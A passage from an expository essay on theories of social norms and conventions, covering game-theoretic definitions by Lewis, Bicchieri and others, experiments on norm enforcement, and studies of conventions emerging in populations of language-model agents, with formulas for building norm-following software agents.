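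The payoffs alone do not help the two friends much. Under the best-known theory for choosing an equilibrium from payoffs, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, they would pick a restaurant at random. People do better by relying on whatever stands out. When Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York with no prior arrangement, most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

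Precedent is another method, but the economist Robert Sugden pointed out that agents can draw different lessons from the same past. Suppose robot A has always travelled north along a corridor and robot B south, each keeping to its right, so that A has always used the east wall. They then swap directions. If A has learned "keep right" and B has learned "A takes the east wall", both will go to the west wall and meet head-on.

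A designer can avoid this by choosing the rule in advance. The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, whom Villatoro quotes, define a social law as a restriction on the actions available to agents. The law turns the original game into a smaller one with only the permitted actions. They call the law a convention if it leaves each agent a single strategy. Unlike Lewis's definition of convention, theirs requires neither expectations nor an equilibrium. For example, a law against defecting would make everyone in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate.

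A law against defecting works only while the designer controls every agent, because an outsider who can still defect will earn 5 points against each law-abiding partner. A law that selects an equilibrium, such as keeping right, is safer in an open system because newcomers have their own reason to follow it. Villatoro objects that the definition also leaves out sanctions. If a norm is left to emerge, the designer doesn't have to foresee every situation, but the agents will miscoordinate while they learn, and nobody chooses which norm they settle on.

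### A game with two names

Researchers often study emergence with the naming game, in which two agents meet, each picks a name, and both score if the names match. Let the names be Q and M, with 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. If an agent expects a share $p$ of its partners to use Q, its expected payoffs are

$$U(Q) = 100p - 50(1-p) = 150p - 50,$$
$$U(M) = 100(1-p) - 50p = 100 - 150p.$$

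Q is the better choice when $150p - 50 > 100 - 150p$, or $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$, so an agent should pick the name it expects more than half of its partners to use. At 60 per cent, Q is worth 40 points and M only 10. At one half, both are worth 25 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The threshold stays at one half for other payoffs, provided that a match is worth more than a mismatch and the payoffs are the same for both names. With ten names, the agent should pick the one it expects the most partners to use, even if that share is well below half.

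Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 copies of a language model, using ten letters as names. They paired the agents at random and gave each one a prompt containing the payoffs, a memory of its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention that there was a group.

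The experiment tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. With every model, the whole group settled on one letter, and all but the oldest model did so by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter. Since the prompt supplied the payoffs, the experiment shows that such agents can select an equilibrium, but not that they would try to coordinate without being asked.

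Any letter would have worked equally well, but some won far more often than others, and which letters won most often differed between models. Individual preference explains part of this. Given the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A first, so the groups settled on A. But when the only choices were Q and M, the groups still favoured one letter, even though no model showed a significant preference on its first move.

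Nearly all the bias among the Llama 3.1 agents arose in ties, when an agent's two earlier partners had used different letters. The agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on the first move, 48.7 per cent on the second and 56.3 per cent on the third. If both earlier partners had used the same letter, the agent chose that letter at least 98.9 per cent of the time, in line with the calculation. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M with probability 0.848, while in the mirror-image case the agent chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. The payoffs favour neither letter in a tie, so this bias did not put the agents at a disadvantage at that stage, but later encounters amplified it into a group-wide preference.

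The researchers also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on. In an earlier, comparable experiment with people, the share was about 25 per cent.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) then varied the size of the group, using four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "her" and "his". Because running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, they measured how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, and simulated agents with those probabilities. The simulations closely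 matched direct runs of the models.

Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". Groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his", although individual agents of all four models began with nearly identical tendencies.

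As groups grew, a larger share of runs ended on the same word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 62.6, 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent of runs ended on "African" in four successively larger populations. Above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. The threshold depended on the model and the words, and ranged from two agents to about 10,000. In a few cases the agents did not settle on one word. Large groups of Llama agents, for example, often kept both "old" and "young" in use.

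Small groups vary because early luck matters. If 24 unbiased agents each pick a word, the split will be 14 to 10 or wider more than half the time, which may be enough to carry the group either way. Among 10,000 agents, the share will usually be within one percentage point of half, so small regular tilts in how agents respond to their memories decide the outcome. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation that has no random term:

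$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. The same starting shares always lead to the same outcome. For some word pairs, universal use of the losing word was also a stable equilibrium, so a large group that already used it would have kept it. But a large group that started with empty memories never reached that equilibrium.

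Young's villages ended up with different terms because each had its own history. A developer who starts the same large system in a hundred places should expect the same convention in all of them, but may not be able to tell which one from a trial with a few agents. It is debatable whether such a predictable outcome is still a norm. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, and mixed groups might behave differently.

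### Equilibrium without obligation

A payoff matrix does not establish that anyone ought to conform to a convention. Lewis expected this objection. He argued that once a convention exists, each person knows that the others expect and want them to conform, and that conforming also serves their own preferences. In his view, people ought, other things being equal, to do what satisfies both their own preferences and those of others, and they can expect reproach if they don't.

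The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Rational agents could follow a convention without regarding it as a norm or blaming anyone for breaking it. The naming game seems to be such a case, since both agents lose 50 points when their names don't match and neither is at fault. Gilbert also described a circle of friends who have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few of them still do. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because hardly anyone conforms.

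An equilibrium can also be unfair. Ullmann-Margalit's norms of partiality, such as rules of property and inheritance, stabilise arrangements in which one side is better off and the other cannot improve its absolute position by acting alone. She thought their impersonal appearance disguises "an exercise of power". A program that bargains for a tenant and stores only the payoffs and the village custom would ask for half the crop if landlords there expect to keep half. Three-fifths for the tenant would also be an equilibrium if landlords expected it, and the program would have no basis for judging which share is fair.

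## Norms as shared expectations and preferences

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people expect of one another and what they prefer to do given those expectations. A tenant may turn down an offer of two-fifths of the crop because other landlords offer a larger share, or because everyone in the village would think it wrong to offer so little. A table of payoffs covers only the first reason, and Bicchieri tried to cover both.

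Bicchieri calls the definition a rational reconstruction. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a precise one and must yield testable predictions. She does not claim that people consciously reason this way, since they often follow norms without thinking and notice their expectations only when someone violates them.

### Bicchieri's conditions

The definition covers situations in which interests conflict but everyone could still gain, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A rule $R$ is a social norm for such a situation if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions:

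1. They know that $R$ exists and applies to situations of this kind.
2. They prefer to follow $R$, on condition that they hold both of these beliefs:
   - an empirical expectation, that enough other people follow $R$;
   - a normative expectation, that enough other people expect them to follow $R$. Some people also need to believe that these others want them to follow it and may reward or punish them.

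"Expect" can mean a prediction or a demand. Bicchieri says she will use "normative expectation" for the demand, although she allows that the belief might just be a prediction. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) remove the ambiguity in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, where the expectation is a person's belief that enough others think he or she *ought* to conform.

On this account, a norm exists when enough people have the conditional preference, but they follow it only when enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. Bicchieri begins her chapter with a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, but bribery is widespread. If most of these people would refuse to pay once they saw others refusing and thought that others expected them to refuse, a norm against bribery already exists there but is dormant.

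The preference to conform has to depend on other people. This rules out habits such as tooth brushing. It also rules out wearing winter coats in Pittsburgh, because people expect one another to wear them but would wear them anyway. Preferences to follow a convention in Lewis's sense do depend on others, but an empirical expectation is enough to support the convention, since conforming is then in each person's own interest.

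Moral rules depend less than social norms on what other people do. Someone who is revolted by killing would not start killing because others did. Bicchieri admits in a footnote that even this kind of commitment can give way, and cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. She therefore locates the difference in people's attitudes rather than in the content of the rule. The same rule, "tell the truth", can be a moral norm for one person and a social norm for another. She suggests distinguishing the two by asking whether the person would still tell the truth if people systematically lied.

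People who meet the conditions can have different motives for following the norm. Some fear punishment, some want to please, and some accept that others are entitled to expect compliance. Only the last motive works well when nobody can see what a person does. Bicchieri concludes that a norm people could break unseen will survive only if a critical number of them regard it as legitimate.

### How many others are enough

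How many others count as "enough" varies from person to person, and whether people conform depends on whether they believe their own threshold has been reached. Suppose five flatmates all think that everyone ought to keep the bathroom clean, and all know that the others think so. Ann and Ben will each clean if at least one other person does. Cat needs two others, Dan three and Eve all four.

If all five clean, each sees enough others cleaning to carry on. If nobody cleans, nobody has a reason to start, even though their preferences are the same. The effect of one person stopping depends on who it is. If Eve stops, Dan still sees three others cleaning, and everyone else continues. If Ann stops for good, Eve sees only three others and stops, which leaves Dan with two, so he stops as well. Cat then sees only one and stops, and Ben stops because he sees none.

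While the flat was clean, all five people behaved identically, so an observer could not have distinguished Ann from Eve. Records of a stable norm therefore give an observer, or an agent that learns from them, little information about how easily the norm would collapse.

### A norm inside the payoffs

Bicchieri also wrote the definition into a utility function, a formula for how much a player wants each outcome. It starts with the player's own material payoff. If somebody violates the norm, it subtracts the largest loss that the violation causes any player other than the violator, multiplied by the player's sensitivity to the norm. For a single violator, the version that Bicchieri and Sontuoso give reduces to

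$$U_i(s) = \pi_i(s) - k_i \max_{m \neq j}\{\pi_m(N_j(s_{-j}),\, s_{-j}) - \pi_m(s),\; 0\}.$$

Here $s$ is what everybody does, $\pi_i(s)$ is player $i$'s material payoff and $k_i \ge 0$ is $i$'s sensitivity. Player $j$ is the violator, who may be $i$ or another player. $N_j(s_{-j})$ is the action the norm prescribes for $j$, given what the others do. The difference inside the braces is what player $m$ would have got if $j$ had complied, minus what $m$ actually got.

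In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that the norm is to cooperate with a cooperator, and that it prescribes nothing to someone facing a defector. If both players defect, neither violates it. If one player defects on a cooperator, the victim gets 0 instead of 3, so the loss is 3. If both players have the same sensitivity $k$, the row player's utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
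|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −3k |
| Defect | 5 − 3k | 1 |

When $k > 2/3$, the norm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two Nash equilibria. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because cooperating with a cooperator yields $3$, which is more than the $5 - 3k$ from defecting. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because defecting against a defector yields $1$, which is always more than the $-3k$ from cooperating.

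Each player therefore has to guess what the other will do. If $p$ is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when

$$3p - 3k(1-p) > (5-3k)\,p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{3k+1}{6k-1}.$$

With $k = 1$, the player should cooperate only if $p$ is above 0.8. With $k = 2$, the cutoff is about 0.64. The cutoff stays above one half no matter how much the player cares about the norm.

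Bicchieri's example uses payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Her condition for cooperation to become an equilibrium, $k > 1$, is correct. But she then sets $k = 2$ for both players and puts the cutoff for $p$ at one half, when it should be 5/7, or about 0.71. The cutoff approaches one half only as $k$ becomes very large. An agent that used her figure and put the chance of cooperation at 60 per cent would cooperate, even though defecting would give it higher expected utility.

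The cutoffs are high because the victim subtracts the penalty too. Bicchieri intends this, since in her account a person who is sensitive to a norm dislikes suffering a violation as well as committing one. A programmer could easily overlook this and subtract the penalty only from the violator's payoff. A cooperator who meets a defector would then get 0 instead of $-3k$, and with $k = 1$ the cutoff would drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Two agents with the same norm and the same sensitivity, one coded each way, would behave differently whenever they put the chance of cooperation between 0.5 and 0.8.

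The function also distinguishes norm followers from benevolent people, who are easy to confuse because both cooperate with cooperators. Bicchieri proposes telling a player that the other will move second and must make the opposite choice. The player must then either exploit the other or be exploited. If the loss is not too great, a benevolent person should prefer to be exploited, but someone who merely follows a norm of cooperation has no reason to. In the table above, defecting on a cooperator is worth $5 - 3k$ and cooperating with a defector is worth $-3k$. The gap is 5 points whatever $k$ is, so even the most sensitive norm follower would choose to exploit.

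Piper argued against Ullmann-Margalit that people who already care about honour were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri would accept part of this, since on her account norm followers are playing a different game. But their preferences depend on what they expect of others, so a person who loses confidence in the others goes back to playing the original game and defects.

The formula has two awkward consequences. It assigns no penalty to a violation that causes nobody a material loss, so someone who wears yellow to a funeral breaks no norm under the formula unless the designer counts the mourners' offence as such a loss. It also counts only the largest individual loss. If Ann leaves the bathroom dirty and each of her four flatmates loses one point, the penalty is based on one point, not four.

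In a later, 2015 version, which they summarise in the 2020 chapter, Bicchieri and Sontuoso instead add up the losses of all the other players, measured against what those players initially expected to get. The penalty now applies only if the player believes that everyone else will follow some rule. Because people often know several rules that might apply, such as equality and efficiency, each player also assigns probabilities to the actions that might count as appropriate. These changes make the function more realistic but require the programmer to specify many more beliefs.

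### A norm that most people dislike

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood proposed a rival definition in 2013. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a principle $P$ is a norm in a group if and only if

1. a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to $P$, and
2. a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

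A normative attitude here is a person's own judgement, emotion or expectation that supports the principle, such as Alice's view that most people should do as $P$ requires. Neither condition is about how people behave or would prefer to behave. Brennan and his colleagues think the function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, so that they can praise and blame each other for what they do. They think this function distinguishes a norm from a shared habit or a common desire.

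The two definitions differ on cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that their private attitudes differ from everyone else's. Bicchieri describes a community where most women dislike wearing the veil and do not think anyone has a duty to wear it. Each woman sees the others veiled, takes this as evidence of deep religious conviction, and infers that they expect her to wear it too. All of them comply, and each may secretly think she is the only deviant.

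This is a social norm that people follow on Bicchieri's definition, because the women know the rule, see others keeping it, believe that others think they ought to keep it, and prefer to comply for those reasons. If hardly anyone else in the community thinks women ought to wear the veil either, the first condition of Brennan and his colleagues fails. Their second condition fails too, because nobody can know something that is false. On their definition, the community has no such norm, though many people mistakenly believe it does.

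Their verdict seems odd given the function they assign to norms. A woman who went out unveiled might well be reproached, even by women who privately agreed with her, so people can hold one another accountable without the attitudes that are supposed to support accountability. But denying that a group has a norm which almost none of its members endorse also has some merit. Bicchieri's definition is better for predicting what the women will do tomorrow, while the rival definition is better for predicting what they would do if they discovered one another's opinions.

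Misjudging others is not enough to create a norm under Bicchieri's definition. The landlords who underestimated how many of their colleagues would accept an unmarried couple also showed pluralistic ignorance, but they said they would accept one themselves. If they meant it, they had no preference for following the supposed rule, and they had no norm against such tenants under either definition.

The definitions also disagree when people would act the same way regardless of others. In one such case, everyone in a town condemns cruelty to animals, knows that the others do too, and would refrain from it whatever the neighbours did. This meets Brennan and his colleagues' conditions for a norm. Bicchieri would call it a moral norm that the townspeople happen to share, since each person's preference for refraining doesn't depend on the others.

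Bicchieri conjectures that norms about private behaviour survive longer than others because pluralistic ignorance persists when people cannot observe what others do. Her example is a rule against premarital sex. People cannot see whether others keep it, so they judge by consequences such as teenage pregnancies. If couples take precautions, everyone may go on believing in a norm that many have abandoned. She also conjectures that such norms may decay very quickly once the extent of the deviance becomes public.

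People can come to believe in a norm that never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2012 model by Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann in which agents update their beliefs rationally but suspect that there may be a social rule. They read too much into one another's behaviour and wrongly conclude that a norm exists. Software agents that infer norms by watching one another could make the same mistake.

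Suppose an assistant advises a newcomer to the veiled community. If it learned the local norms from a confidential opinion survey, it would tell her that nobody minds if she goes unveiled, and residents might treat her badly. If it learned them by asking residents what their neighbours think, it would tell her to wear the veil, which is safer advice. But an assistant that gave everyone this advice would help preserve a rule that hardly anyone wants.

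### Where the content of fairness comes from

In *Fairness and Social Norms*, Hausman (2008) praised Bicchieri's theory of norms but argued that it cannot explain how people play ultimatum games without an additional theory of fairness. In these games, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Hausman also criticised the way Bicchieri builds norms into preferences.

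The utility function shows why one might want such a theory. It takes as an input the function $N$, which specifies what the norm prescribes. If $N$ prescribes an even split, $k$ measures how much a player minds departures from it, but the formula does not explain why 50:50 is fair and 60:40 is not.

Bicchieri's chapter offers material for a reply. She sees nothing inherently good in norms of fairness beyond their role in distributing goods within a particular social structure. In traditional authoritarian societies, people share goods by rank, and those who get less accept this as just. If she is right, anthropologists and historians have to explain what $N$ prescribes, and a general theory of fairness would describe something that does not exist. In *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (2010), she answers other critics of the book (Nichols, Gintis, and Skyrms and Zollman) and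 discusses what an adequate game-theoretic representation of norms should be.

An experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, bears on the dispute. Proposers in an ultimatum game could offer 5 dollars each, or 8 dollars for themselves and 2 for the responder, or they could let a coin decide between these two divisions. Most participants believed that most others would regard both the even split and the coin as fair. The experimenters then varied what the responders knew:

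- When responders knew about the coin and could see whether the proposer had used it, proposers chose it more often than in the other two conditions.
- When responders did not know that the coin was an option, proposers chose the even split considerably more often than the coin.
- When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether an 8–2 division had come from it, the most common choice was simply to take 8 dollars.

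Proposers who cared only about fair outcomes, or only about fair procedures, should have chosen the same way each time. These proposers seem to have picked whichever acceptable rule favoured them, and to have followed neither when nobody could catch them. That supports Bicchieri's emphasis on expectations, but it is weak evidence that the proposers felt any obligation. Responders could reject offers they suspected were unfair, so fear of losing the money would produce much the same pattern.

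### When people do not do what they preach

In ordinary life the two kinds of expectation usually match. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) made them conflict in a dictator game. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and can keep all of it, because the other player cannot reject the division.

Before choosing, some dictators heard that most players in an earlier session had been generous, and others heard that most had been selfish. Other groups heard either that earlier players thought one *ought* to be generous or that they thought one ought to be selfish. Further groups received both kinds of information. When the messages did not conflict, each kind affected what the dictators expected and how much they gave. When the messages conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference.

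Bicchieri's definition predicts that if a dictator in a dictator game hears that people recommend generosity but practise selfishness, the conditional preference for generosity will not take effect, because the empirical expectation is missing. For the same reason, posters saying that corruption is wrong may achieve little in a city where everyone can see officials taking bribes.

However, the simpler theory that people just copy others could explain much of the same result. On this theory, a message about what people approve of works only because it changes beliefs about what people do. Someone who hears that most players favour generosity will probably guess that most of them are generous. Bicchieri and Xiao's statistics don't rule this out. When the messages conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect on their choices once the researchers controlled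 for what dictators expected others to do.

Schram and Charness (2015) had a group of uninvolved people advise dictators on what they ought to do, and the advice affected the dictators' choices. The advisers were not dictators, so their views were less direct evidence of how dictators behave. The result supports normative expectations somewhat better for that reason, although a dictator might still have assumed that others would take the same advice.

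Two norms can also conflict. In a trust game, an investor may hand a fixed sum to a trustee, who can then return part of it. Xiao and Bicchieri (2010) ran one version in which both players began with the same amount. Returning money both reciprocated and made the players more equal, and most trustees returned some. In the other version, the investor began with twice as much, so a trustee could make the two equal only by keeping everything. Most trustees in this version returned nothing, and investors correctly expected to get less back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that when it is unclear which principle applies, people support the one that favours them. An agent that stores several norms will need a rule for choosing among them. If that rule is to maximise its own utility, the agent will behave in the same self-serving way.

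### Paying people to guess the common answer

The experiments above depend on measuring what people think others approve of. Ordinary surveys do this poorly because respondents may give their own opinions or say whatever makes them look good. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013), participants read a description of a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action would be. They earn money if their rating matches the one other participants in the same situation gave most often, which gives them a reason to report what they think others approve of.

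The rating task is itself a coordination game, much like choosing a meeting place in New York. The best strategy is to report what one thinks others will regard as the common view, so the answers reveal shared beliefs about approval instead of private opinions. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how different people would act, with the formula

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a).$$

The first term is the value of the money from action $a$, $N(a)$ is the action's appropriateness rating, and $\gamma$ is the weight a person gives to appropriateness.

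They applied the formula to several versions of the dictator game, using a new experiment and data from earlier studies. People share different amounts in different versions, and most theories of social preferences could not explain the changes. For example, a theory in which people dislike unequal payoffs predicts the same choice whenever the available payoffs are the same. The ratings and money together did predict the changes. The importance of the ratings relative to money was also fairly constant across experiments, so researchers can use ratings from a new version of the game to predict how people will play it.

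In an invented example, a dictator has 10 dollars, the value of money is its amount, and ratings run from −1 to 1. An even split is rated 0.9 and keeping everything is rated −0.8. For a dictator with $\gamma = 3.5$, the split is worth $5 + 3.5 \times 0.9 = 8.15$ and keeping everything is worth $10 - 3.5 \times 0.8 = 7.2$, so the dictator shares. If the payoffs stay the same but the story changes so that people find keeping the money more excusable and rate it −0.3, keeping everything is worth $10 - 3.5 \times 0.3 = 8.95$, and the same dictator keeps the 10 dollars.

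People might rate actions in their own favour, just as the trustees seemed to choose principles that favoured them. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that the ratings did not differ by role. Paying people to match others' ratings probably explains this, since a dictator who skews the ratings in favour of dictators will match fewer people and earn less.

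The method does not detect pluralistic ignorance. Women who all privately disliked the veil would still earn the reward by rating its absence as inappropriate. The researchers would then record a norm that fits Bicchieri's definition, but they would not learn that hardly anyone supports it. They could find this out by also asking participants for their private opinions and comparing the two sets of answers.

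The formula also has no term for what other people do. A rating of 0.9 for sharing adds the same amount to the utility of sharing whether everyone shares or nobody does, which is hard to reconcile with Bicchieri and Xiao's result. To fit that result, the weight or the ratings would have to change when people learn that others are selfish.

### Beliefs, thresholds and a weight

A programmer can combine the two approaches by letting Bicchieri's expectations switch Krupka and Weber's norm term on and off:

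$$u_i(a) = V(\pi_i(a)) + \gamma_i\, g_i\, N(a), \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \ge \tau_i \text{ and } q_i \ge \theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent stores two beliefs: $p_i$, the share of others it expects to follow the norm, and $q_i$, the share it thinks would say it ought to do so. It also stores a threshold for each belief ($\tau_i$ and $\theta_i$) and the weight $\gamma_i$.

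With both thresholds set at one half, the dictator with $\gamma = 3.5$ and the original ratings splits the money if it believes that 70 per cent of others share and 80 per cent think it should. If it then learns that only 40 per cent share, the norm term falls to zero and it keeps all 10 dollars, even though 80 per cent still think it should share. The formula cannot produce generosity in an agent that sees others giving but believes that few of them think it a duty. To be generous in that case, the agent would need a separate tendency to copy others.

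An on-off switch is a crude model of people who half-comply. Benjamin and colleagues (2010), whose model Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, have each person weigh a private preference $x_0$ against the action $x_C$ that their social group prescribes. The best choice is

$$x^* = (1-w)\,x_0 + w\,x_C,$$

where the weight $w$ grows with the strength of the person's attachment to the group. Someone who would like to work 40 hours a week, in a profession that prescribes 60, will work 45 if $w$ is 0.25. Like a mean, this works only for quantities such as hours or speeds.

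An agent must also update its beliefs. Suppose an agent has Bicchieri's utility function with $k = 1$, so that it needs $p$ to exceed 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma above, and it estimates $p$ as the fraction of its past partners who cooperated. If 9 of its first 10 partners cooperated, it puts $p$ at 0.9 and cooperates. One defection lowers the estimate to 9/11, or 0.82, and it still cooperates, but a second lowers it to 0.75, and it begins to defect. It then needs four cooperative partners in a row before it cooperates again, and each time it defects in the meantime, it lowers that partner's estimate of $p$. A group of such agents can lose a norm through a few accidental defections, even though all of them would prefer to keep it.

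Agents built on language models have no such variables for a programmer to inspect, so researchers have to test their expectations by observing their behavior. Their play in the naming game suggests that they respond to something like an empirical expectation, but that game did not involve views about which letter was right. Bicchieri and Xiao's design would be more informative. An experimenter could give copies of a model the same dictator game, telling some what earlier players had done, some what earlier players thought was right, and some both, with the two pieces of information in conflict. A model that split the money evenly in every condition would be generous but would not be following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

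The two beliefs also require different evidence. An agent can estimate $p$ by watching what others do, but seeing people share money, however often, is compatible with any value of $q$, since they may share out of kindness, caution or habit. To estimate $q$, the agent has to ask others what they think it ought to do, read what they write, or see how they react when somebody keeps all the money.

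## Norms as rules that a group enforces

When somebody breaks a rule, others may object, gossip or stop cooperating. Some theorists think a rule that nobody would enforce in such ways is not a norm. Their definitions are comparatively easy to program, but these theorists have to explain why anyone bothers to punish, and why people often obey when nobody could punish them.

### Definitions that rely on enforcement

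In 1990 the sociologist James Coleman defined a norm about an action as existing when the socially recognised right to control the action belongs to people other than the person acting. For example, smokers could once decide for themselves whether to smoke in a restaurant, and a norm arose when other diners gained the right to object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coleman expected norms to emerge where actions have externalities, meaning effects on other people for which nobody pays or receives compensation. Sanctions make the person acting bear some of those effects. Hechter and Opp report that critics find this kind of theory "too rosy", because duels and vendettas also became norms.

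The political scientist Robert Axelrod wrote in 1986 that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. His definition does not mention rights, and it makes norms a matter of degree. By this measure, the norm against cutting in line was fairly weak in the New York lines that Milgram studied, since many intruders met no objection.

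The sociologists Christine Horne and Stefanie Mollborn define norms as group-level evaluations of behaviour. On their definition, sanctions express the norm, so a group could have a norm that nobody has yet broken.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast combined evaluation and punishment in a 2012 theory of law. In their theory, a group needs a shared classification of actions as punishable or not, and ordinary members who punish the actions classified as punishable. The classification has to be shared because a single punisher is often too weak. Suppose a trader gains 3 points by cheating a customer, and each of two customers brings in 2 points of business. The trader still comes out 1 point ahead if one customer boycotts, but 1 point behind if both do. The customers can therefore deter cheating only if they agree on what counts as cheating.

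### Who pays to punish

Punishing rule-breakers takes effort and may start a quarrel, while the whole group benefits from the order it maintains. A self-interested member would therefore leave punishment to others, and if everyone does, nobody punishes. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

Axelrod simulated norm enforcement among 20 players. A player who broke the rule gained 3 points and took 1 point from each of the others. Anyone who saw the violation could punish it, which took 9 points from the violator and 2 from the punisher. Players differed in boldness, which was how much risk of being seen they would accept, and in vengefulness, which was their probability of punishing a violation they saw. Players with higher scores had more offspring. At first, vengeful players drove boldness down. But players lost points by punishing, so vengefulness then declined, after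 which boldness could rise again and the norm tended to collapse.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that people must punish violators. Players could now also punish anyone who had let a violation pass. Each punishment still took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the person punished. Punishing a violator therefore lost a player fewer points on average than letting the violation pass if the chance of being caught doing so was above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The norm held in all five of his runs.

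Punishing the shirkers seems only to move the problem back a step, since that punishment also burdens whoever carries it out. Axelrod avoided the regress by assuming that each player was equally vengeful towards violators and shirkers. The result is also fragile. When José Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005, they could obtain the opposite outcome by running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters.

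Everyday punishment may harm the punisher less than Axelrod assumed. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes gossip, exclusion and confrontation as common kinds of punishment. Gossip and exclusion avoid direct contact with the violator, which lowers the risk of retaliation. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that researchers also disagree about whether people accept a loss to punish others outside economic games and outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

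Even when outsiders punish, they may be reacting to the harm rather than the breach of a norm. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* points out that people who refuse to cooperate may attract more punishment when they are rare simply because it costs less to punish one defector than many. An observer could mistake this for punishment of unusual behaviour.

### Punishment can sustain bad rules

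In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, published *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In their model, some individuals obey a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and also punish anyone who fails to punish.

Punishment can sustain a rule almost regardless of its content. Suppose that each of 20 members gives up 5 points by following a rule, and that each would take 1 point from anyone who broke it. A violator keeps 5 points but loses 19, whether the rule protects the water supply or requires everyone to hop to work. Once everyone complies, members rarely have to punish anyone, so they give up little by maintaining the threat.

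Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested the idea with 232 students in Melbourne, who played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every student received 30 units of money and could pay up to 20 of them into a group account. In the harmful version of the game, each unit paid in returned 0.2 units to each member, so the contributor lost 0.8 units and the group as a whole lost 0.2. In half the groups, students could then spend 1 unit to deduct 3 from another member.

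The average contribution was 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 with it. In a version where the group broke even, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6. Students who contributed more than the rest of their group did most of the punishing, and those who contributed less received most of it.

The damage in the harmful version was modest. Punishment raised contributions by 2.7 units a round, and 0.2 of each extra unit was wasted, so the average student lost 10.8 units over 20 rounds, or about 43 Australian cents. This excludes the cost of the punishment itself.

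To find out whether the students were enforcing a norm, Abbink and colleagues used Krupka and Weber's method, paying 115 other people to guess how most participants would rate each possible contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, and the average ratings generally favoured contributions above 5 units. Even with punishment, then, the average student gave less than the raters thought proper. Some raters first saw the record of a group that had been able to punish. The more punishment they saw, the more harshly they judged giving nothing, although groups that punished more may also have differed in other ways.

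Some students may have punished for profit. A punisher who spent 1 unit would recover it if the punished student then contributed 5 extra units over the remaining rounds. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that such threats could explain some of the punishment, and that some students may have had a personal moral commitment to generosity. Rewards can also keep a wasteful practice going. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that inefficient contributions increased when participants could reward one another.

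An agent that learns its standards from sanctions will therefore learn harmful rules as readily as useful ones.

### A classifier and a penalty

To represent an enforced rule, a programmer needs a permissibility classifier, a function that labels each action as acceptable or unacceptable, and a penalty:

$$U(s,a) = u(s,a) - q(s)\,P\,\bigl(1 - C(s,a)\bigr).$$

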